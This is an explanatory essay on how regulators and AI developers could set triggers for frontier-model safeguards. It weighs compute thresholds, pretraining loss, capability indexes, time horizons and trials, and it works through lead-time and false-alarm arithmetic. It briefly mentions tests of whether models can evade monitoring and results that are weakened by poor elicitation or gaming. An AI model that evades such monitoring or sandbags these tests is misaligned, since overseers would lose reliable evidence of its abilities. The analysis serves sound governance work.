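Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, engineers estimate it as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) that the model uses for each prediction and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training run. Each parameter takes about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software works out how to correct it. A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

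That model would fall between the two compute thresholds that lawmakers have set. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ FLOP, the same figure as President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked.

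Lawmakers had sensible reasons for using compute. A developer can estimate it in advance, a small company cannot reach either line by accident, and in 2023 the models trained with the most compute were generally the most capable. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the EU's line covered the best models of the day, while the American line would cover only their successors. The lines are an easy way to decide whose models deserve a closer look, but neither marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

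By early 2025, the reasoning behind the laws' compute thresholds was already weakening. Caputo (2025) pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the laws largely assumed more pretraining was the path to more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to "reasoning" models. Developers make these by giving a pretrained model a lot of *reinforcement learning* (RL), a later training stage that rewards high-scoring outputs. The model learns to write out long chains of working before it answers. SB 53 counts the operations used for RL, but not those the model later uses to answer questions. Letting a model work on a problem for ten times as long may produce a much better answer without changing the training total.

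Better algorithms also make a fixed compute threshold less reliable over time. If new methods cut the compute required for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 would take a ninth as much in 2026, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

In December 2026, two of Anthropic's founders disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, did so in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and Sam McCandlish, the chief architect, in posts on X. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan's remark that many of the models "used considerably less" and links to McCandlish's clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning.

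Because the disclosure says only "most", the largest models, Fable and Mythos, could still have exceeded 10²⁶, as Vladimir Nesov noted in reply to backslashN. His guesses for Fable 5 go as high as about three times that. The disclosure therefore shows that the American threshold misses models near the frontier, though not necessarily the most capable ones. A company that has trained one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer under SB 53, so the bigger worry is a rival that reaches the same abilities without ever crossing it.

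According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan argued that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it put no limit on the speed of its research. It would still need enormous compute for experiments, generating training data and RL. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the compute required really fell by two-thirds a year, a tenfold lower threshold would offset about two years of progress. The change would bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation, so asking for it makes the disclosure more believable, although a company also gains from appearing efficient.

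Unlike most AI metrics, compute is the same physical quantity everywhere, but a regulator still has to decide what to count. For example, a small model may learn from the outputs of a much larger one, and its total looks tiny if the developer leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

Developers measure pretraining loss by having the model predict text that it did not see in training. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the loss is the average of −ln p over the whole text, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gave the right tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 in a two-token text, the losses would be 0.69 and 1.39, which average 1.04. *Perplexity* is e raised to that average, here about 2.8, which is equivalent to choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Lower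 loss and perplexity mean better predictions.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed building shared safety limits on this number. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, regards AI progress as mainly progress in training better predictors of text, which other methods then harness. Under his proposal, each developer would promise not to go below a given loss until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a named milestone. After that, the next limit would apply. He also published OpenAI's own losses, measured on a fixed set of the company's internal code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the abilities he associated with them:

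| Model | Loss | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |

The strongest argument for using training loss is that it avoids two weaknesses of capability tests. A test covers only the abilities that somebody thought to test, and it stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. A developer can also measure loss before RL begins. Pachocki said that solutions to long-open mathematical problems began arriving "one after another" in a single company chat thread soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He expects further abilities that will change the field at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what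 they will be and thinks perhaps nobody is testing for them. He thinks a similar jump in AI research itself is possible from 2027.

If nobody can predict which ability arrives at which loss, a limit of 0.70 rests on the general expectation that something important will happen near that level. Pachocki acknowledged this and other weaknesses. Nobody knows how low loss can go. Each company measures loss on its own data, so OpenAI's figures cannot be compared with Anthropic's. Training a model to reason step by step also greatly improves its abilities without lowering its pretraining loss.

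Even a perfect predictor could not predict every word of a text, so training loss has a floor above zero, and we don't know where it is. Suppose loss falls from 0.76 to 0.73. If the floor is 0.40, the developer has closed 8% of the remaining gap. If the floor is 0.65, the same improvement closes 27% of it. Equal reductions in loss may therefore reflect very different gains in ability.

### How fast loss is falling

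*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits a line with one bend to OpenAI's losses for models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the method used to fit the trend, and METR's range is roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

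There are two reasons not to extend the steep part of the line very far. First, OpenAI published figures for only 13 models, most of them from before the bend. Second, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the jump largely matches what people already knew. On that account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then caught up in 2026 by fixing the problem and applying two years of accumulated research at once.

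OpenAI's unreleased model of November 2026 had a loss of 0.732, according to 机器之心. If loss fell by 0.156 a year, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months. But between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a loss of 0.761, the average fall was only about 0.04 a year. At that rate, reaching 0.70 would take more than nine months. Anyone relying on lead time should plan for the shorter figure, because the slower average includes the two years in which OpenAI's pretraining had stalled.

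The measurement may explain part of the pattern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the older models divided text into tokens differently from GPT-4o and its successors, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. If a new method produces 20% fewer tokens from the same text, each token carries more information, and a model that predicts the text equally well will have a 25% higher loss per token. This could hide real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape might be an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had little held-out data. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the jump.

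Anthropic's figures partly support him. Its training loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models in 2024 and early 2025, then to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. A fault in OpenAI's data wouldn't explain a faster fall at Anthropic.

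### Where loss and capability came apart

A falling loss is useful as a trigger metric only if it goes with rising ability. One way to check is against a *capability index*, a single score that combines a model's results on many tests. Kaplan compared the two using Anthropic's internal version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. 机器之心 gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
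|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The losses are comparable only within each company. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost exactly the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A rule blocking models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

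Reinforcement learning explains most of this. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length, but did not train GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 this way. The training method therefore makes a large difference to ability even among models with the same loss, which Prentice's fourth criterion rules out for a surrogate. Loss predicted ability better among models trained in the same general way. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher.

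Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (November 2026), measured the effect across 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. He fitted the equation

index = a + b × loss + c × release date,

so that c shows how much the index rises each year among models with equal loss. The answer was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of the pace would have continued with loss held constant. A cap on loss could therefore at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the closed models of the leading companies. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially if a cap led companies to put all their effort into other methods.

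The study's results are also fairly encouraging for the use of loss as an indicator. Loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in the index, and the result was much the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or a mixture. Companies could produce comparable losses as Ivanov did, by adjusting for the models' different tokens and using text from after every model's training data ended. For closed models, an outside evaluator would have to run the measurement inside each company and keep the text secret, because a developer could train on any text it had seen.

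Loss is also a poor guide to the timing of progress, since it would have led observers to miss one acceleration in capabilities and predict another that the capability indexes did not show. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. During that period, the best score on Epoch AI's index began rising faster, with a 90% acceleration that Epoch dates to April 2024, around the time reasoning models were being developed. In early 2026, loss began falling several times faster, but neither Epoch's index nor METR's own showed a matching break.

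In a research note, METR researchers offer a hypothesis to explain the second mismatch, the one Techkoll describes. Models differ in how well they work through a problem over many tokens of output, and progress in that skill can raise test scores even when loss hardly moves. OpenAI's models may have combined this skill and low loss in different proportions at different times. A more worrying possibility is that the indexes have become too insensitive at the top to register a real jump in capability.

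Kaplan concluded that loss is an excellent research tool but that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. He added that companies could easily make their loss look worse and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. He would keep loss as an early warning and add capability indexes, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but the two sides hardly dispute the facts, since Pachocki himself pointed out the blind spot. They disagree about how much it matters.

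### What a capability index measures

Tests that challenged a model in 2023 are trivial for one released in 2026, so no single test can rank both. An index gets round this by linking tests that overlap. In a common approach, which Epoch AI's index follows, each model has an ability C, each test has a difficulty D and a slope a, and the model's expected score on the test is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

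A statistician finds the values of ability, difficulty and slope that best fit all the scores at once. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.1, a model ten points more able should score 73%, and further steps of ten points raise the score to 88%, 95% and 98%. The first step adds 23 percentage points, while the last adds only three. On a test of 100 questions, chance alone typically moves a score near 95% by about two points, so a tester could hardly distinguish the models scoring 95% and 98%. People call such a test *saturated*, and an index needs new, harder tests as models improve.

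The resulting score has a margin of error large enough to matter for triggers. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Frontier scores have been rising by 16.6 points a year, according to the trend Ivanov cites, so this seven-point interval covers about five months of progress. A developer that wanted six months of lead time could lose most of it to uncertainty about its model's score.

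An index also averages over differences that a regulator may care about. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable led in software engineering, 167 to 164. The software score is probably more relevant to a rule about cyberattacks, and it reverses the ranking. However, gaps of two or three points may be within the margin of error.

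The choice of tests can determine whether progress appears to be speeding up. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures and found it in three. The exception was the measure it built from WeirdML, a test in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. RL training had not concentrated on tasks like that, so WeirdML may not have reflected the change for the same reason that pretraining loss didn't. Alternatively, the other three measures may have overstated how general the change was.

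METR's *time horizon* is easier to interpret than an index. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI agent completes half the time. KIberblick reports that it currently doubles about every 3.6 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so the measure is a good guide to the speed of progress. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error of that size could make a threshold such as "tasks that take a person a week" take effect about 4.3 months early or late.

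Test results also depend on how testers count success, as they did with the simulated network attack. KIberblick reports that on the coding test SWE-CoWork, the best agents pass nearly two-thirds of the individual checks but fully complete only 8 of 101 tasks.

### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

Karnofsky pointed out that a developer can rule out a danger if the model fails a test easier than the feared task, but passing that test doesn't show that the model can do the task itself. To show that, the developer needs a test at least as hard as the real task, so that a model could pass only if it had the ability. Failing this test is much less reassuring than failing the easier one, because the model may still manage the real task.

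Most existing tests are easy, and they lose their value as models improve. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that 95% of dangerous models would pass a certain question set. If only 10% of harmless models pass it, a pass raises the probability of danger to 51%. A few years later, when 80% of harmless models pass, a pass raises it only to 12%. A failure is reassuring in both cases, because it lowers the probability of danger to below 3%, but the share of new models that fail drops from about four in five to fewer than one in five.

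This has already happened with the biology question sets, where the best models outscore experts. Developers can write harder sets, but each new one costs more and stays useful for less time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A task that takes a skilled person a week is expensive to build and more expensive to calibrate, because several skilled people have to spend a week on it. The researchers had to estimate how long a person would need for some of METR's existing tasks, because no one had completed them.

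A model's failure on a capability test also rules out danger only if the testers tried thoroughly to elicit the ability. Somebody may later find a better prompt or tool that draws it out, and the earlier result then stops being reassuring even though the model hasn't changed. When a test can no longer rule out an ability, the developer has to rely on safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Showing that safeguards work takes the stronger kind of evidence that drug regulators ask for.

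### Test scores against results in the world

Epoch AI has compared models' scores on standard tests with their performance on work its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather background information and use tools, as an employee would, and people graded the results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons to expect models to do worse on this work than on ordinary benchmarks. Benchmark designers usually try to separate new models from old ones instead of comparing models with people, they choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks.

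In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with average scores of 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers six models tested the next month, none of which met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

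A 17-point gap between models with the same index score strongly suggests that the index leaves out something that matters at work. But the study covers one small organisation with demanding standards, and another employer might rank the models differently. A model that is too unreliable to be a good employee may also still be dangerous, because an attacker may need it to succeed only once in fifty attempts and can discard the failures.

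The closest evidence on biological risk comes from a randomised trial in a real laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of harmless tasks that together resemble a more demanding procedure. All of them could use the internet, but only half could also use AI models. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and those judging the results did not know who had used AI.

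Of the novices with AI, 5.2% completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. Access to models that outscored experts on written questions had not increased the share of novices who could do the whole job. Laboratory work evidently requires manual skill and the judgement to notice that something has gone wrong, as well as knowledge.

But those percentages are only about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or nearly tripling it. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 6% to 12%, the trial would have needed about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as it had. It can rule out a very large effect on completing the whole series, but not a smaller one that would still worry a regulator.

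The separate tasks are more informative because more people completed them. The AI group did better on four of the five. The largest difference was on a task where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The models of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little without transforming what they could do.

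The paper appeared about half a year after the trial ended, when more capable models were already available. By December 2026 the models it tested were well over a year old. A trial like this is too slow to be a trigger for each new release, but it can show how well cheaper tests predict real outcomes. If developers repeated it every year with the latest models and a larger group, they would have the outcome data that a surrogate index needs.

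None of these metrics is good enough on its own, and they suit different jobs. Compute can determine which developers have to test. A sharp fall in loss is a reason to test earlier and more thoroughly. The trigger should be based on tests of the specific danger, with occasional trials to check those tests. The grades below are judgements about how well each metric would work as a trigger in late 2026.

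| Metric | Timing | Validity | Comparability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Good: developers can estimate it before training | Poor: misses better algorithms and time spent reasoning | Fair: same unit everywhere, but counting rules differ | Low |
| Pretraining loss | Good: available before RL | Fair for pretraining, poor for the finished model | Poor between companies until they share a test text | Low |
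| Capability index | Fair: needs a working model | Fair for general ability, poor for a specific danger | Good if testers use the same settings | Moderate |
| Time horizon | Fair: needs a working model and long tasks | Good for the speed of progress, fair for its level | Good for models tested on the same tasks | High |
| Questions about a specific danger | Fair: needs a working model, but quick to run | Good for ruling out, poor for ruling in | Fair: many companies use unpublished tests | Low once written |
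| Hand-graded real work | Fair to poor: people must grade each result | Good for the jobs tested | Fair: depends on the graders' standard | High |
| Randomised trial with novices | Poor: results take months | Best available for help to novices, but imprecise when small | Fair: few trials, with different tasks | Very high |

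## Setting the threshold: lead time and the cost of error

A regulator who has chosen a metric must also choose the threshold at which safeguards are required. The right threshold depends on how long the safeguards take to install and how much worse it is to install them too late than to install them unnecessarily.

### How far below the danger to set the threshold

Suppose a developer tracks its models' time horizon and judges that a model would become dangerous at 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. The horizon doubles every four months, the safeguards take eight months to install, and the developer tests every two months. A model could pass the threshold the day after a test, so the developer would find out two months later and then need eight more months to install the safeguards. In those ten months the horizon would double 2.5 times, growing by a factor of 2^2.5, or about 5.7.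 The threshold therefore has to be set at about 28 hours, roughly one sixth of the dangerous level.

In general,

threshold = dangerous level ÷ 2^((s + t)/d),

where s is the time the safeguards take, t is the time between tests and d is the doubling time. The table changes one or two of these at a time.

| Doubling time | Time to install safeguards | Time between tests | Threshold as a share of the dangerous level | Threshold in the example |
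|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 2 months | about 1/6 | 28 hours |
| 2 months | 8 months | 2 months | 1/32 | 5 hours |
| 4 months | 8 months | 1 month | about 1/5 | 34 hours |
| 4 months | 2 months | 2 months | 1/2 | 80 hours |
| 4 months | 24 months | 2 months | about 1/90 | 1.8 hours |

Testing twice as often raises the threshold only slightly. Preparing the safeguards in advance, so that they take two months to switch on instead of eight, raises it from a sixth of the dangerous level to half, which means fewer false alarms. Faster progress has the largest effect, and it lowers the threshold. Halving the doubling time squares the safety factor, from 5.7 to 32, so a threshold that was sensible in January may be far too high by summer.

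KIberblick reports a 3.6-month doubling time for METR's time horizon. At that rate, the threshold in the first row would be about one seventh of the dangerous level. If the measured horizon could also be too low by a factor of 2.3, the size of error ErnestScribbler considered, the developer should divide the threshold by 2.3 as well and act at about one sixteenth of the dangerous level.

The formula assumes that capability grows smoothly, but companies release models one at a time. If one model has a horizon of 27 hours and the next has 81, the developer passes the 28-hour threshold and uses up most of its safety margin with one release. The danger is then about four months away, half the time the safeguards need.

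### Anthropic's safety buffer

Anthropic tried to deal with such jumps in the first version of its policy. The policy used *effective compute*, roughly the training compute a model would have needed without improvements in training methods. In 2023 Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to design tests that a model would trigger at one sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model that passed the trigger point just after one test would have at most four times that effective compute by the next, still a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

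This sixfold buffer covered the gap between tests but not the time needed to install safeguards, because Anthropic had promised to pause training if they weren't ready and to manage its finances so that it could afford to. A company that really will pause can leave that time, s, out of the formula. In the first example, its threshold would rise from one sixth of the dangerous level to about 70% of it. The company would have far fewer false alarms, but if an alarm was real, it might have to pause training for eight months while its competitors continued.

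How long the buffer lasts depends on how fast effective compute grows. Anthropic uses ninefold growth as an illustration in a later version of the policy. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, a factor of six lasts about ten months, and the last factor of 1.5 lasts about two months.

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because it could not make such predictions confidently with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough estimates, and judged the risk minimal because capabilities were still improving fairly smoothly with scale. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and responded by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not rush the elicitation.

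Better elicitation is valuable, but the extra three months it takes mean the threshold has to be lower by a factor of 1.7, assuming a four-month doubling time.

The revised policy put the burden of proof on Anthropic instead of setting a fixed buffer. The company had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in techniques that outsiders could use. If it could not, it would treat the model as having reached the threshold. This is a sensible response to a quantity nobody can measure, but its effectiveness depends on how strictly the evidence is judged, and Anthropic judged its own evidence at the time.

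### Safeguards that take years

Eight months is optimistic for some safeguards. The slowest is probably security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model's weights. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025), written by METR's policy director, describes the problem. Most company policies borrow a scale of security levels from the research organisation RAND, on which level 3 should deter criminal hacking groups and higher levels are meant to deter states. People disagree about whether, and for how long, a company can hold out against a determined state.

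Painter warned that security could become the bottleneck in a company's model development. Some developers reach the frontier with fewer than 30 employees, and one person told him that meeting the security requirements might mean halting work and reassigning the whole team. He also thought that if-then commitments were already helping, because managers who saw that security might one day delay a product hired more security staff.

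AI Lab Watch, which tracks companies' safety practices, argues that a developer can't wait until it needs SL5, the top security level, to start working towards it, because getting there in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. That estimate is based on impressions from conversations with security specialists, but other work also suggests that developers need to start early. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) aims for 2028 or 2029 and begins with buildings, hardware and staff, because developers have to plan those years ahead. RAND warned in 2024 that if AI improved rapidly, adequate security would require investment to start immediately.

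If installation takes 24 months, the threshold in the example falls to 1.8 hours. Painter reported in early 2025 that models roughly matched skilled AI researchers over the first two hours of a research task. A trigger set at 1.8 hours would therefore have been met almost two years ago, so a developer who expects to need this security and hasn't started installing it is already late.

A company can split its commitment in two. A low threshold starts the slow preparation, such as designing a secure data centre, and a higher one brings in the measures that slow researchers down every day. A false alarm at the low threshold then uses some engineering time but doesn't delay a product. AI Lab Watch similarly urges companies to work towards being able to switch on SL5 quickly.

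### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

Lead time shows how early a trigger must take effect if the danger is real, but often nobody knows whether it is. A developer can then err by restricting a harmless model (a *false alarm*) or by releasing a dangerous one (a *miss*).

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, given everything the developer knows, including the test result. A false alarm costs C_F and a miss costs C_M, both measured against making the right decision. If the developer restricts the model, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. If it goes ahead, the expected cost is p × C_M. Restricting is cheaper when p × C_M is greater than (1 − p) × C_F, which rearranges to

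p > C_F/(C_F + C_M).

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1/11, or 9.1%. A developer who considers the two mistakes equally bad should act only when the probability is above 50%.

Suppose that 10% of new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous. The test flags 80 of them along with 180 harmless models, and clears the other 740, of which 20 (2.7%) are dangerous. That is well under the 9.1% threshold, so the developer can go ahead with a model that the test clears. Of the 260 flagged models, 31% are dangerous, so the developer should restrict those.

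Suppose instead that the test catches only 25% of dangerous models, perhaps because the testers did a poor job of eliciting the models' capabilities or the developer gamed the result. The test then clears 795 models, of which 75, or 9.4%, are dangerous. That is above the threshold, so passing the test no longer justifies going ahead. The developer should restrict every model whatever the result, and so has no reason to run the test.

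The decision switches at a catch rate of 28%. Nobody can estimate the catch rate of a real AI test precisely enough to distinguish 25% from 30%, since hardly any models are known to be dangerous. The calculation is more useful for showing that the chance of danger before any test, 10%, was already above the threshold. A developer who wants to proceed therefore needs a test good enough to bring that probability below the threshold, and an inconclusive result is a reason to hold back.

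The same costs help set the threshold. If the developer lowers it, the test flags more models, both dangerous and harmless. Suppose a lower threshold would catch 95% of dangerous models but also flag 40% of harmless ones. The table shows the total cost for 1,000 models, counting each false alarm as 1.

| Rule | Harmless models restricted | Dangerous models released | Cost if a miss counts as 10 | Cost if a miss counts as 100 |
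|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict no models | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Higher threshold | 180 | 20 | 380 | 2,180 |
| Lower threshold | 360 | 5 | 410 | 860 |
| Restrict every model | 900 | 0 | 900 | 900 |

The higher threshold is slightly better when a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and much worse when it is a hundred times as bad. The two thresholds do equally well when a miss is 12 times as bad. Above 108 times, even the lower threshold lets through too many dangerous models, and restricting every model does the least expected harm. People who believe a miss could end civilisation are therefore consistent when they say no existing test could reassure them.

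### Who sets the costs

A company loses sales when a false alarm delays its product, but other people suffer most of the harm from a missed danger. Suppose a false alarm costs $1 billion and a miss does $100 billion of damage, of which the company expects to bear $10 billion in lawsuits and lost business. Delay is then worthwhile for society as a whole if the chance of danger is above about 1%, but for the company only if it is above 9.1%. The company would accept a model with a 2.7% chance of being dangerous that everyone else would reject, even if they all agreed about the evidence.

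This is the main reason for letting someone else decide how much each kind of error matters. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the US government should be able to block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk, through a defined procedure that limits arbitrary or secret decisions. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he is asking for a power that the government could use against his own company. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports giving the government this power. He expects contested judgement calls and many serious problems, but thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh their own risks and benefits in the public interest.

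Competition makes a false alarm more harmful, though people disagree about how much. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. On that view, a needless pause would harm the public as well as the company. The argument suits a company that wants to keep going, but that doesn't make it wrong. Painter thinks developers will quite likely feel pressure to cross their own thresholds because a rival has crossed one. He wants any company that crosses its threshold to admit publicly that it is no longer managing the risk adequately.

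Some people assign an enormous cost to restraint. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, partly because everyone alive would eventually die without it. Others think careful engineering cannot make the risk small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but regards even Anthropic's standards as badly inadequate for what comes next. If both sides put almost unlimited costs on the mistake they fear, C_F/(C_F + C_M) can be anything between 0 and 1, and the formula is only useful for identifying where they disagree.

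People can agree on how much to give up for safety without assigning a value to catastrophe. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who limits how much service customers may lose and how long new capabilities may be delayed, then minimizes the probability of catastrophe within those limits. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research, with most of the shift coming early, cuts that probability from 75% to 51%. If the starting probability is 25%, the same approach cuts it to 14%. Two people who disagree by a factor of three about the risk could therefore support the same plan. The result assumes that more computing power produces useful safety knowledge, which pessimists doubt.

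### Measures that need no trigger

If safeguards take longer to install than the warning time any indicator provides, or if tests miss too many dangerous models, a developer has to act without waiting for a threshold to be crossed. Painter thought missed detections were a growing problem and suggested triggers based on incident reports or on how much a company's staff use the models, but those would give even less warning than tests.

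The simplest alternative is a *standing safeguard*, which applies to every model. In 2023 Anthropic limited access to its model weights to employees whose jobs required it, without waiting for any test result. Monitoring also works well as a standing safeguard, because a company that starts late, as OpenAI did with some of its training runs, cannot go back and observe what it missed.

A *fixed waiting period* prevents a developer from using a new model for some purpose until a set number of days have passed. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes how one could work. The developer starts the clock by sending an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights. Until the period ends, staff may use that version only for safety testing, though they may continue training it. The period might begin at 10 days and rise to 90.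 The auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific emergency.

Even this proposal requires some measurement, because the wait applies only to models substantially more capable than the last model to complete it, and harmless models below a minimum level are exempt. But a mistake in that measurement matters less than a mistake in a trigger, since the developer only has to compare two of its own models and doesn't need to know how close either is to being dangerous.

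Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The wait is meant to keep AI from speeding up its own development too quickly. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

Forecasters expect waiting periods to delay AI progress only modestly. Lifland estimates that the longer wait, if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. For the 14-day wait, he estimates delays of about two weeks and four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) get similar results in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, with superintelligence arriving 126 days later under a 60-day wait and 37 days later under a 14-day one. The delays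 are short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

A *cap on research compute* limits the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the explosive phase of AI progress by about a year. In their example of a company without a cap, the share is 64%. Under the cap, each company would log every job on its chips, classify it as capability research or not, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check.

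Larsen and Dean call their estimate rough and admit that they have no precise definition of capability research. They would count work that improves both capability and safety as capability research, which is safer but penalises some useful work. The logs would be useful even without a cap. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could break almost any such rule, including a waiting period, on computers that nobody monitors.

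### Anthropic's training delay

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

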